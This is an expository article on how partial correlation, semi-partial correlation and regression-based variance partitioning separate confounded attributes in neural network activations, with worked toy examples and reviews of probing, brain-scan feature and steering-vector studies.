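# Partial correlation and regression controls for confounded attributes in neural network representations

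## What does it mean for two attributes to be confounded in a neural network?

Partial correlation and regression controls are statistical methods for testing whether a neural network's internal activity tracks one property of its input, or only appears to because that property tends to occur with another. Researchers need these methods because properties of natural data are usually correlated. For example, particular words tend to be nouns, and ripe bananas tend to be yellow.

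A neural network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. Each number is the activation of one unit, and the whole list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. In Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every piece of text. An attribute is any property of the input that a person can label, such as the shape of an object in a picture or the grammatical category of a word.

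To find out whether the activations carry an attribute, researchers usually fit a decoding probe, a small model that predicts the attribute from the activations. Most probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each label and pick the label with the highest sum. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't fitted on, the attribute is decodable.

Two attributes are confounded in a neural network when they are correlated in the dataset, so a measured link between the network's activations and one attribute may be due to the other. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) warns of this using the case of a probe that names a word's grammatical category correctly 85% of the time. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so activations that merely identify the word are enough for a high score. The probe can learn that "walk" goes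 with "verb", an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and memorize the categories of thousands of other words in the same way. The activations need not represent "verb" as such, and only words that change category with the sentence, like "drink" in "to drink" and "the drink", would show that the probe had memorized each word's category.

Confounding can undermine a conclusion about a network. Several studies of ELMo, an early language model, found that probes for grammatical category did better on its first layer than on its second, which could suggest that the first layer represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang (2019) offered another explanation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The first layer is closer to the model's word representations, so it may be easier to identify individual words there with a probe and predict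 the category from them.

### Three meanings of "entangled"

Researchers often call confounded attributes "entangled", a word that covers three situations that need different remedies. First, the attributes may be correlated in the dataset. Second, their directions in the representation may overlap (an attribute's direction is how the units' activations change when only that attribute changes). Third, one attribute may partly determine the other by definition, as a country determines its continent.

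A toy layer with two units shows that correlation and overlap can each occur without the other. The inputs are pictures of red or blue squares and circles. Let *s* be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue.

Suppose a dataset contains 45 red squares, 45 blue circles, 5 blue squares and 5 red circles. Squares are red and circles are blue in 90 of the 100 pictures, and the pairing is reversed in the other 10, so the correlation between shape and colour is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose also that unit 1 of a network equals the shape label *s* and unit 2 equals the colour label *c*. The directions for shape and colour, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are then orthogonal. Unit 1 responds only to shape, but its correlation with colour is still 0.8, and a probe that reads only unit 1 predicts colour correctly for 90 of the 100 pictures.

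Now take a balanced dataset, with 25 pictures of each kind, so that shape and colour are uncorrelated. This time let colour affect both units:

unit 1 = *s* + 0.6*c*

unit 2 = 0.8*c*

Shape still has the direction (1, 0), but colour has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between them, a standard measure of overlap, is 0.6. Unit 1 correlates with colour at 0.6/√1.36, or about 0.51. Here the correlation reflects a real effect of colour, since changing a blue square to red changes the unit's activation.

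| | Lopsided data, separate directions | Balanced data, overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of shape and colour in the dataset | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cosine between the two directions | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of unit 1 with colour | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Change in unit 1 when colour flips and shape stays | 0 | 1.2 |

The unit that colour doesn't affect has the higher correlation with colour, 0.8. This correlation would fall to zero if the dataset had equal numbers of each picture. Rebalancing would not remove the 0.51 correlation, which comes from how the layer combines the attributes.

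A probe can still read both attributes when their directions overlap. In the balanced example, a linear formula recovers them exactly (*c* is unit 2 divided by 0.8, and *s* is unit 1 minus 0.75 times unit 2). But overlap causes problems for editing, because deleting everything along colour's direction also deletes 36% of the variance due to shape.

Both situations arise in trained networks. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks that represent more attributes than they have dimensions, which causes interference between the attributes. This can happen even when the attributes are uncorrelated, because there are too few dimensions to give each attribute its own. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that attributes can also share dimensions because real structure in the data makes sharing natural.

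*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same correlations in the data can lead a network to arrange attributes differently, depending on how many dimensions it has. The paper trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on twelve artificial attributes whose correlations ran in a circle, much as neighbouring months share vocabulary. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks that could filter out negative interference arranged the attributes in a matching circle. With six to ten, the attributes formed opposed pairs. With twelve, each attribute had its own direction at right angles to the others, and the weights no longer showed the circle.

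Two attributes can also be dependent by definition, in which case the examples that would separate them do not exist. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a test set of entities with several attributes each, including 3,552 cities labelled with country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone helps to predict its country without determining it. A researcher could therefore look for more cities that break the usual link between timezone and country, but could not find a French city on another continent, because the labels place France in Europe.

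A network may still handle two attributes separately when no dataset can separate them, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of some pairs. They test for separate handling by copying part of the model's representation of one city into its processing of another. If copying from Tokyo to Paris makes the model place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language, the copied part contains information about continent but not language. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes the country, continent and language of cities, generally found evidence that methods of this kind can locate and separate the three.

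Grammatical category and word identity are strongly correlated in ordinary text. The word "of" is almost always a preposition, though "drink" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. You can't infer much about which noun a word is from knowing that it is a noun. We also can't tell from text alone whether a particular network represents the two attributes along overlapping directions.

### Does correlation in the data decide what a network encodes?

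Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, expected, roughly, that a network trained on correlated attributes would encode both. They tested this on images in which they controlled the correlation. Each image contained one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They rendered 100 versions of every combination, 100,000 images in all, and drew training sets of 4,900 in which two of the attributes matched with a chosen probability. At a probability of 0.5, half the triangles might be red, with the others taking a colour at random from the remaining options. A probability of 0.1 meant no correlation, and 1 meant a perfect one.

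They then trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to predict one target attribute. After training, they froze each network and fitted linear probes to its upper layers, one for each attribute, including the attributes it had not been trained to predict.

Hermann and Lampinen also ran probes on the same networks before training, when the weights were still random. A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, so a high score after training does not prove that training put the attribute there. They called an attribute enhanced if it became more decodable than in the untrained network, and suppressed if it became less so.

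The target attribute was always enhanced. The correlated attribute generally stayed the same or declined, rather than rising steadily with the correlation as predicted. The decline was about the same at weak and fairly strong correlations. The correlated attribute was slightly enhanced only at a matching probability of 0.9, the highest in this series.

A separate set of runs used a perfect match, so that either attribute would do equally well for the task. One of them always came out substantially more decodable than the other: colour beat shape, and shape beat texture, which is also their order in the untrained networks. When colour and shape were interchangeable, shape became harder to read from two of AlexNet's layers than it had been before training, despite predicting every label. (The probes must have seen images in which the attributes came apart. Had colour and shape always matched,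 they would have been one label under two names, and the scores would have had to agree.)

A network can even rely more on an easy clue than on a harder one that is more reliable. In a further experiment with strings of 32 binary digits, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network two clues to the label. The hard clue required a nonlinear combination of digits and was right 90% of the time. The easy clue required only a weighted sum, and they varied how often it was right. When the easy clue was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard clue.

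These are early results on small synthetic tasks, and a linear probe can miss what a layer encodes nonlinearly. The results also don't rule out an effect of correlation. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well an attribute predicts the label and how available it is (roughly, how readily a network learns it). Both influenced which attribute the networks relied on. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), using its own measure of availability, found that a misleading label became more available the more closely it correlated with the true one. This seems to conflict with the flat curves of 2020, but the measurements differ, since availability during learning is not the same as decodability afterwards. Correlation in the data seems to be one influence among several, so an analyst who knows that shape and colour match in 80% of the training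 images cannot infer from this alone whether the network encodes both.

### Three questions about an attribute

The question "Does the network represent grammatical category?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion arises when researchers answer one of them and report the result as an answer to another.

A probe tests whether an attribute is decodable, and for some purposes that is all one needs to know. Someone worried that a speech model leaks the speaker's identity does not much care how a probe recovers it.

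An analyst can test whether an attribute explains variance in the activations (how much they differ from input to input) beyond what its correlates explain. To test grammatical category, for example, the analyst predicts the activations from word identity, then adds category and checks whether the prediction improves. In the lopsided picture dataset, colour can be decoded from unit 1 with 90% accuracy but explains nothing beyond shape, because shape already predicts that unit perfectly. In real models, by contrast, Shen and colleagues found that syntactic attributes improve the prediction even when the regression already includes lexical ones.

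Neither a high probe score nor a large share of variance establishes whether a network uses an attribute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two statistically independent attributes through separate outputs. The easy attribute was the value of a single input digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each attribute determined one output. Yet in the layer just before the outputs, the easy attribute accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only around 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*. Because the attributes were independent, confounding does not explain this difference. A regression can therefore measure both shares correctly and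 still mislead anyone who treats them as measures of importance.

A probe can also decode information that the network makes little use of. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, and split those activations into thousands of simpler components. They ranked the components by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. The top components in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random components flipped 1%. This is one probe on one model, but it shows why testing whether a model uses information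 requires changing the activations and observing the output.

Partial correlation and regression address the question about variance. They use only observed activations, so they can separate an attribute from its measured correlates but cannot establish how the network uses the attribute.

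## What does a partial correlation compute, and what has it been used for?

A partial correlation measures how closely two variables vary together after an analyst subtracts from each what a third variable predicts. In neural network research, the two variables are usually a unit's activation and an attribute of the input. The third, called the control variable, is a correlated attribute that might explain the link.

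Suppose a unit in a language model is more active for sentences with more clauses. Such sentences also tend to be longer, so the unit may only track length. To check, an analyst fits a straight line that predicts the unit's activation from sentence length, then subtracts the prediction from each activation to get a residual. The analyst does the same for the number of clauses. Each sentence now has two residuals, which measure how far the unit's activation and the number of clauses are above or below what the sentence's length predicts. The partial correlation is the correlation between these residuals. It should be close to zero if the unit tracks only length and straight lines describe the effects of length well.

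With a single control there is no need to compute the residuals. Penn State's *Multivariate Conditional Distribution and Partial Correlation*, a university course text, gives a formula that needs only the three ordinary correlations. Write U for the unit, A for the attribute and C for the control:

partial correlation = [*r*(U,A) − *r*(U,C) × *r*(A,C)] / √{[1 − *r*(U,C)²] × [1 − *r*(A,C)²]}

Suppose the unit correlates at 0.6 with the number of clauses and at 0.8 with length, and clauses and length correlate at 0.7. The product 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 is the correlation we would expect between the unit and the number of clauses if they were related only through length. The actual correlation is 0.04 higher. Dividing this by the denominator, 0.6 × 0.714 or about 0.43, gives a partial correlation of about 0.09.

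Controlling for length nearly eliminates the unit's correlation of 0.6 with the number of clauses. Controlling for the number of clauses only lowers the unit's correlation with length from 0.8 to about 0.67, so length looks like much the better explanation. The result also depends heavily on how strongly the two attributes correlate. If the number of clauses and length had correlated at 0.75, the partial correlation between the unit and the number of clauses would have been exactly zero, and at 0.8 it would have been −0.11.

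### Is 0.09 different from zero?

The significance test resembles the one for an ordinary correlation. For a partial correlation *r* computed from *n* inputs with *k* control variables,

*t* = *r* × √[(*n* − 2 − *k*) / (1 − *r*²)]

The analyst compares *t* with a t distribution that has *n* − 2 − *k* degrees of freedom, so each control removes one. With 1,000 sentences, our partial correlation of 0.09 gives a *t* of about 3 on 997 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.003. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.15.

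So the remaining link is statistically significant but tiny. The test checks whether the correlation is exactly zero in the population the sentences came from, and 1,000 sentences are enough to detect anything beyond about 0.06. With only 100 sentences, the same 0.09 would give a *t* of 0.9, which is far from significant. Datasets for neural networks are often far larger than 1,000, so readers learn very little from a report that a unit's link to an attribute "remains significant after controlling for length" unless they also know the size of the correlation.

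### Regression, shares of variance and the inverse matrix

The analyst could instead use multiple regression to predict the unit's activation from length and the number of clauses together. If all three variables have a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient for clauses is 0.04 / (1 − 0.7²), or about 0.08. At the same length, one extra standard deviation of clauses goes with about 0.08 standard deviations of extra activation. The numerator is the same 0.04 as before, so the coefficient and the partial correlation always share a sign and are zero together, and their significance tests agree exactly. However, a partial correlation always lies between −1 and 1, while a standardized regression coefficient has no limits and is harder to interpret, as Artner, Wellingerhof and colleagues (2020) point out in *The shape of partial correlation matrices*.

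To find the share of the unit's variance that belongs to the attribute, which neither number gives, the analyst squares the semi-partial (or part) correlation. This is the correlation between the unit's original activation and the attribute after the control has been removed from the attribute only. Here it is 0.04 / 0.714, or about 0.056. Its square, 0.003, is the attribute's unique share. Adding clauses to a regression on length raises R² (the share of variance explained) by this amount, from 0.640 to 0.643. The squared partial correlation is larger, about 0.009, because it measures the same gain as a fraction of the 36% of variance that length left unexplained.

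Partial and semi-partial correlations can differ greatly. In the balanced toy dataset, where unit 1 equals *s* + 0.6*c*, the unit correlates with colour at 0.51. Controlling for shape removes *s* from the unit and leaves 0.6*c*, which correlates perfectly with colour, so the partial correlation is 1. The semi-partial correlation is still 0.51, and its square correctly shows that colour accounts for 26% of the unit's variance. Someone who read the partial correlation as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that the unit encodes only colour.

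This is also a case where controlling for a variable strengthens a correlation. Penn State describes such increases as rare, but they are easy to produce in a network whose units mix several attributes, because removing one attribute's contribution makes the others easier to detect.

An analyst with several controls regresses the unit and the attribute on all of them at once. Penn State's example uses scores from 37 people on four parts of an intelligence test. Scores on the Information and Similarities parts correlate at 0.77. Controlling for the other two parts, Arithmetic and Picture Completion, lowers the correlation only to 0.71 (*t* = 5.82, 33 degrees of freedom, 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.84), so those two parts explain little of it.

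When there are many variables, a single calculation gives the partial correlation of every pair, controlling for all the others. The analyst arranges the covariances of all the variables in a matrix and inverts it. If *P* is the inverse, the partial correlation of variables *i* and *j* is

−*P*ᵢⱼ / √(*P*ᵢᵢ × *P*ⱼⱼ)

For our three variables, the inverse of the correlation matrix has −0.220 in the cell for the unit and clauses, and 2.80 and 1.98 in their diagonal cells. The formula gives 0.220 / √(2.80 × 1.98), which is 0.09 again. Textbooks often state this identity for normally distributed variables, but Artner and colleagues note that it holds for any distribution, provided the matrix has an inverse. It has no inverse if one variable is an exact weighted sum of the others. They also explain the minus sign, which causes confusion. If each of the two variables is regressed on *all* the others,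 including its partner, the correlation between the residuals has the same size as the partial correlation but the opposite sign.

### Categories and ranks

Many controls are categories, such as the speaker of a recording or the layer of a network. The analyst codes them with indicator variables, one for each category except the last. Each indicator is 1 for inputs in its category and 0 for the rest. Regressing a variable on these indicators and taking the residuals subtracts each category's average from it. A partial correlation that controls for speaker therefore measures how closely the unit and the attribute rise and fall together among recordings of the same speaker. Controlling for 50 speakers uses 49 degrees of freedom.

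When word identity is the control for grammatical category, subtracting each word's average leaves almost no variation in category for a word like "of", which is nearly always a preposition. The result therefore depends almost entirely on words like "drink", which can be a noun or a verb.

A partial correlation is undefined when the control removes all of a unit's variation. In the lopsided picture dataset, unit 1 equalled the shape label exactly, so after a control for shape, its residuals are all zero and the formula for its partial correlation with colour becomes zero divided by zero. If the unit had a little random noise, the partial correlation would exist and be close to zero, which is the right answer because colour did not affect that unit.

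Activations often contain a few extreme values, which can dominate an ordinary correlation. A common remedy is the partial Spearman correlation, which replaces every value by its rank and carries out the same procedure on the ranks. According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Covariate-Adjusted Spearman's Rank Correlation with Probability-Scale Residuals*, the traditional version does not estimate any sensible population quantity. They define a replacement based on the probabilities that pairs of observations are ordered the same way or opposite ways on the two variables.

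The practical harm may be small. Suppose a unit and an attribute are jointly normal, each correlates with the control at 0.8, and they are related only through it. The ordinary partial correlation is then exactly zero, while the rank version converges to about 0.01 as the sample grows. A large enough dataset would make that value statistically significant, but it is too small to mislead anyone who looks at the size of the correlation.

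### When does zero mean independence?

A partial correlation of zero between a unit and the number of clauses, controlling for sentence length, excludes only a linear relationship between them. Conditional independence means that once you know the sentence's length, knowing the number of clauses gives you no further information about the unit. This is a much stronger claim because it excludes relationships of every shape.

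A partial correlation of zero means that the unit and the attribute are independent given the control if all three are jointly Gaussian (every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve). Every relationship among them is then a straight line with the same scatter all along it, so no dependence remains once the linear link is gone. Artner and colleagues explain that for other distributions, a zero rules out only a linear link between the residuals. Baba et al. (2004) make the stronger claim that zero partial correlation and conditional independence are not closely related outside the Gaussian case.

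A unit's partial correlation with sentiment, given review length, can be zero even when sentiment completely determines the unit's activation. For example, a unit might be equally active for glowing and scathing reviews and inactive for lukewarm ones. Its partial correlation is zero if the reviews are evenly balanced and their length is unrelated to their sentiment.

Conversely, two variables can be independent given the control and still have a partial correlation that does not approach zero as the data grow. Korn (1984) showed this for both ordinary and rank partial correlations in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence*. It can happen, for example, when the control has a curved effect, which a straight line removes only in part.

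These warnings matter more for neural networks than for blood pressure or test scores. An attribute with two values, such as "noun or not", cannot be Gaussian, and neither can a unit whose activation is zero for most inputs. So in most analyses of representations, a partial correlation summarizes the linear relationship that remains after the control, and it cannot establish on its own that the control explains everything.

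### Labelling features in a brain-scan model

Alzheimer's disease and ordinary ageing produce overlapping changes in the brain, and the disease becomes more common with age. A network that reads brain scans may therefore contain units that seem to detect the disease but respond to age. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used partial correlation to tell units that track the disease from units that track age in BrainIAC, a model trained on more than 85,000 brain scans.

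At each layer, BrainIAC represents a scan as 768 numbers, and a single number can respond to a mixture of things. Rather than work with these numbers directly, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a representation from a longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Each number in the list is a feature, and the hope is that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. This list had 1,536 features, and at most 16 could be active for a scan. Most features in such networks usually go unused. An added training term, which encouraged similar scans to produce similar features, left 161 features in use at the ninth layer, compared with 23 without it.

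Nerrise and colleagues computed the partial Spearman correlation, controlling for age, between each feature in use and the patient's sex, diagnosis, APOE4 status (a genetic risk factor) and five other conditions, including hypertension and diabetes. In 1,288 tests, about 64 would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no feature were related to any of these variables, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They labeled each feature with the variable that had the strongest significant partial correlation. If no variable was significant but the feature correlated with age, they labeled it "aging".

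This procedure labelled seven features as related to Alzheimer's disease. Without the control for age, it labelled none, because every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis.

Two things changed between the analyses, so the contrast doesn't show the effect of the control alone. Without the control, age was a candidate for each feature's label and always had a stronger correlation than diagnosis. Once age was controlled for, it could be the label only if no other variable was significant. A feature could therefore correlate strongly with age and very weakly with diagnosis, and still count as a disease feature. In the 13,218 scans of the main dataset, a partial correlation of about 0.02 would be significant before the correction for multiple tests. The disease label means only that diagnosis has the strongest association left after controlling for age.

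Other results give the labels more support. Nerrise and colleagues tried to predict which of 926 patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, as 343 of them did. They measured AUC, the probability that a patient who developed the disease receives a higher score than one who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The seven disease features reached 0.720, while thirteen features with labels for other conditions reached only 0.507. Age, sex and APOE4 status, without any scan, reached 0.643, so the disease features probably contain information beyond age. However, removing them from the full set lowered the AUC by only 0.017, so they are not essential.

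The partial correlations also replicated in another population. Nerrise and colleagues applied the same features, without retraining, to 1,266 scans from an Australian study. Across features, the age-controlled correlations with diagnosis in the two datasets had a correlation of 0.89, which would not happen if the original pattern were due to chance in one group of patients.

The p-values are hard to trust because the 13,218 scans came from only 1,974 people, an average of almost seven each. Nerrise and colleagues kept one scan per person for the prediction test but don't describe doing so for the labelling. Repeated scans of the same brain are not independent evidence about Alzheimer's disease, and a test that treats them as independent will find too many significant correlations.

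### Predicting where steering works

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to push its output towards some behaviour, such as honesty or refusing a request. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that don't. Steering works well for some behaviours and at some layers, but fails for others. Two papers from 2026 looked for a measurement that would predict in advance whether steering would work.

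Any such search has to account for depth. Many properties of a network change steadily from the first layer to the last, so two of them can correlate across layers only because both change with depth. Both papers use partial correlation to control for depth.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 multiple-choice datasets covering personality traits, truthfulness and safety. They used the first half of each dataset to build a steering vector at each layer and measure how well the two kinds of example separated there. They used the second half to measure steerability, meaning how steeply the model's preference for the desired answer rose as they increased the steering strength.

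Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the averages of the two kinds of example divided by the total variance within each kind. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 across all models, datasets and layers. They then used indicator variables to control for either the layer or the dataset.

| Measurement | Partial correlation given dataset | Partial correlation given layer |
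|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.74 (ranks: 0.56) | 0.74 (ranks: 0.72) |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.33 (ranks: 0.20) | 0.07 (ranks: −0.05) |

Controlling for dataset subtracts each dataset's average, so it compares layers within a dataset and helps in choosing which layer to steer. Controlling for layer helps in judging which behaviours can be steered at all, because it compares datasets at the same layer. The signal-to-noise ratio does well in both columns, though its rank correlation of 0.56 suggests that it orders layers less reliably than datasets.

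Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the differences between paired examples occupy. It had modest positive correlations with steerability in every model, from 0.16 to 0.39, but these almost disappeared when layer was held fixed. As Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude, it probably reflected how representations change with depth.

They found the same pattern in 300 configurations of artificial data, where they knew the true direction of each behaviour. The configurations differed in how many attributes they contained and how much the attributes overlapped. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. The typical correlation within a single configuration was 0.92, so differences between configurations had not produced the overall correlation. For intrinsic dimension, the overall correlation was −0.42, but the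 correlation within configurations was 0.006. In this second analysis, they controlled for configuration by computing a separate correlation within each one, without regression. This is often the simplest way to control for a category.

Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that, despite their controls, an unmeasured third variable could make both examples easy to separate and behaviours easy to steer. They also controlled for layer and dataset separately, not both together.

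Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed a different measurement. A language model's final step turns the last layer's representation into a prediction of the next word. Billa defines a middle layer's linear accuracy as the share of prompts for which this step gives the right word when applied to that layer's representation instead. Unlike a probe, this measurement requires no training.

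The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. For each family and layer, Billa compared the linear accuracy with how much steering at that layer raised the probability of a chosen answer. The rank correlation was 0.777 over all 130 combinations of family and layer, and ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 within families.

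Both quantities increase with depth. Linear accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in every family and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. When Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled partial correlation was 0.507 (p < 10⁻⁹). Within families, it ranged from 0.37 for geography, which was not significant, to 0.87 for sequences.

Some of the drop from 0.777 to 0.507 may come from a change of method rather than from controlling for depth, because the first figure is a rank correlation and the second is an ordinary one. The control is also weaker than Bhattarai and Alhanai's. It removes only a straight-line trend with depth, but linear accuracy stays flat for most of the network and then rises sharply. Two quantities that both follow that curve will still correlate after the straight-line trend is removed. Indicator variables for the 26 layers would have removed a shared curve of any shape.

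Billa also tried an ordinary probe. It distinguished the target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

### Are the layers of one model separate observations?

The significance test assumes that the observations are independent. The unit discussed earlier correlated with clauses at 0.09 given length, across 1,000 observations. If those observations were 100 sentences, each entered ten times, the duplication wouldn't change the correlation, but the formula would still use *n* = 1,000 and give a *t* of 3. The correct figure for 100 sentences is 0.9, so a result that could easily be chance would look solid.

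In the models that Billa studied, each block adds its output to the representation it received, so neighbouring layers hold much the same numbers and are far from independent. The p-values in Billa's paper match the standard formula with all 130 combinations counted as separate observations, even though these combinations come from 26 layers of a single model.

The control for layer number addresses this problem only in part, although Billa argues that it does so directly. It removes the overall trend, but neighbouring layers can still depart from that trend in similar ways. If we fit a straight line to Billa's published linear accuracies for arithmetic across the 26 layers, the residuals are positive in layers 0 to 7, negative in layers 8 to 21, and positive in layers 22 to 25. They change sign twice, whereas independent residuals would change sign about a dozen times.

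How much this weakens the result depends on how many independent observations the data are worth. A partial correlation of 0.507 with one control is significant at the 5% level with 17 independent observations but not with 16. Five families with strong dependence between layers might be worth more or fewer than 17, and nobody has estimated the number. The association is probably real, but "less than one in a billion" is not a believable measure of the remaining doubt.

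Billa also ran a permutation test, which does not use the t distribution. It shuffles the steering effects among the layers within each family and recomputes the correlation. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a rank correlation as high as 0.777. Because the shuffling stays within families, the test shows that differences between families, such as one being easier to steer overall, did not create the correlation.

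However, the test adds little on the two points at issue. It uses the raw correlation, with no control for depth. Shuffling the layers destroys any trend with depth, so the real data would show a stronger correlation than the shuffled data even if the two quantities had nothing in common except that both rise towards the end of the network. Shuffling also disrupts the similarity between neighbouring layers, as Billa acknowledges. Two unrelated smooth curves correlate highly by chance much more often than two scrambled lists do, so the test underestimates how often chance alone would give a large value. A better test would use the residuals and shuffle blocks of neighbouring layers instead of single layers.

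The same question arises for Bhattarai and Alhanai, who treat each pairing of a dataset and a layer as one observation. This gives 1,216 observations for the 32-layer Llama model and several thousand when six models are pooled, enough that they could report even the rank correlation of −0.05 in the table above as statistically significant. A cautious reader might count only the 38 datasets. The correlation of 0.74 for the signal-to-noise ratio would still be significant, with a *t* of more than 6, but a correlation of 0.07 would not, with a *t* of about 0.4. Even 38 may be too many, because some of the datasets are closely related. For example, three of them measure a desire to persuade people to be more helpful, more honest or less harmful.

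The cleanest remedy is to let each independent case contribute one observation. Billa does this in a separate experiment with 24 pairs of opposites, such as "Europe or Asia" and "hot or cold". For each pair, the analysis uses only the highest linear accuracy at any layer and the largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation between them was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Because the comparison is between concepts rather than layers, depth cannot produce this correlation. Billa notes that part of it is still trivial, because concepts with almost no linear accuracy also have almost no steering effect. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B (9 concepts) and Gemma-2-2B (12 concepts).

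## How is one attribute's contribution to a whole layer isolated?

A partial correlation describes one unit, but a layer has hundreds. The speech model wav2vec2-base has 12 layers of 768 units, so testing whether it tracks pitch beyond what the speaker's identity explains would produce 9,216 partial correlations.

A layer could encode pitch well even if each unit's correlation with pitch looked negligible. Suppose that, after controlling for confounds, each of a layer's 768 units correlates with pitch at only 0.05, and the rest of its activity is noise that is independent across units. Summing the units cancels most of the noise, and the sum correlates with pitch at about 0.81.

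Many attributes also take more than one number to describe. Speaker identity, for example, needs a set of indicator variables, and a partial correlation handles only one variable at a time.

Researchers analyse the layer as a whole, either by predicting its activations from labelled attributes (encoding) or by predicting an attribute from its activations (decoding). The two approaches use different controls for a confounded attribute.

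### Predicting the activations from the attributes

The encoding route has four steps:

1. Make a table with one row for each input and a block of columns for each attribute. A category such as speaker takes a block of indicators, and a quantity such as pitch takes one column.
2. On part of the rows, fit a regression that predicts every unit from all the columns.
3. On the remaining rows, measure R², which is one minus the squared prediction errors divided by the total squared variation, with both sums taken over all units.
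4. Delete one attribute's columns, refit the regression and measure R² again. The drop is the attribute's unique share.

Refitting the regression without the deleted attribute lets the remaining attributes explain as much variance as they can, so the drop in R² includes only variance that they cannot explain. If the analyst instead set the deleted attribute's coefficients to zero without refitting, the drop would also include variance that the other attributes could have explained. For a single unit, the drop after refitting equals the squared semi-partial correlation when both are computed on the data used for the fit.

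The analyst needs the held-out rows because extra columns can never lower R² on the rows used for fitting. A regression of one unit on 100 columns of random numbers, fitted on 1,000 rows, would have an R² of about 0.10 on those rows and about zero or less on new ones. Most analysts also use ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep them stable when the columns are numerous or correlated.

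With two attributes, A and B, three regressions are enough to split the explained variance:

unique share of A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

unique share of B = R²(A and B) − R²(A)

shared variance = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

The three parts add up to R²(A and B). Researchers call this variance partitioning. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) applies these formulas to brain activity, with a language model's representations as A and interpretable semantic representations as B. It tests each part against 1,000 shuffles that keep neighbouring time points together, to avoid treating them as independent.

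In the lopsided picture dataset, shape *s* and colour *c* correlate at 0.8, unit 1 equals *s* and unit 2 equals *c*. Shape explains all of unit 1's variance and 64% of unit 2's, so its R² for the layer is 0.82. Colour's R² is also 0.82. Together they explain all of the layer's variance, so each has a unique share of 0.18, and the shared variance is 0.64.

This layer encodes shape and colour in separate units, yet nearly two-thirds of its variance counts as shared. That shared variance comes entirely from the correlation between shape and colour in the dataset, so shared variance is not evidence that a network merges two attributes. The three regressions also give no basis for dividing the shared variance between the attributes, which is a serious problem when collinearity is strong.

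Shared variance can be negative, because it is a difference between R² values, not a variance. Suppose a unit equals *s* − *c*. It is zero for red squares and blue circles, which make up 90 of the 100 pictures, and +2 or −2 for the 10 exceptions. You can't identify an exception from its shape alone, so shape explains only 10% of the unit's variance, and so does colour. Together they explain all of it.

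| | R², shape alone | R², colour alone | R², both | Unique share of each | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, *s* and *c* | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| One unit, *s* + *c* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| One unit, *s* − *c* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

The unique shares in the last row add up to 1.8, so they cannot be parts of a single whole. A negative value means that the two attributes predict more together than the sum of what each predicts alone.

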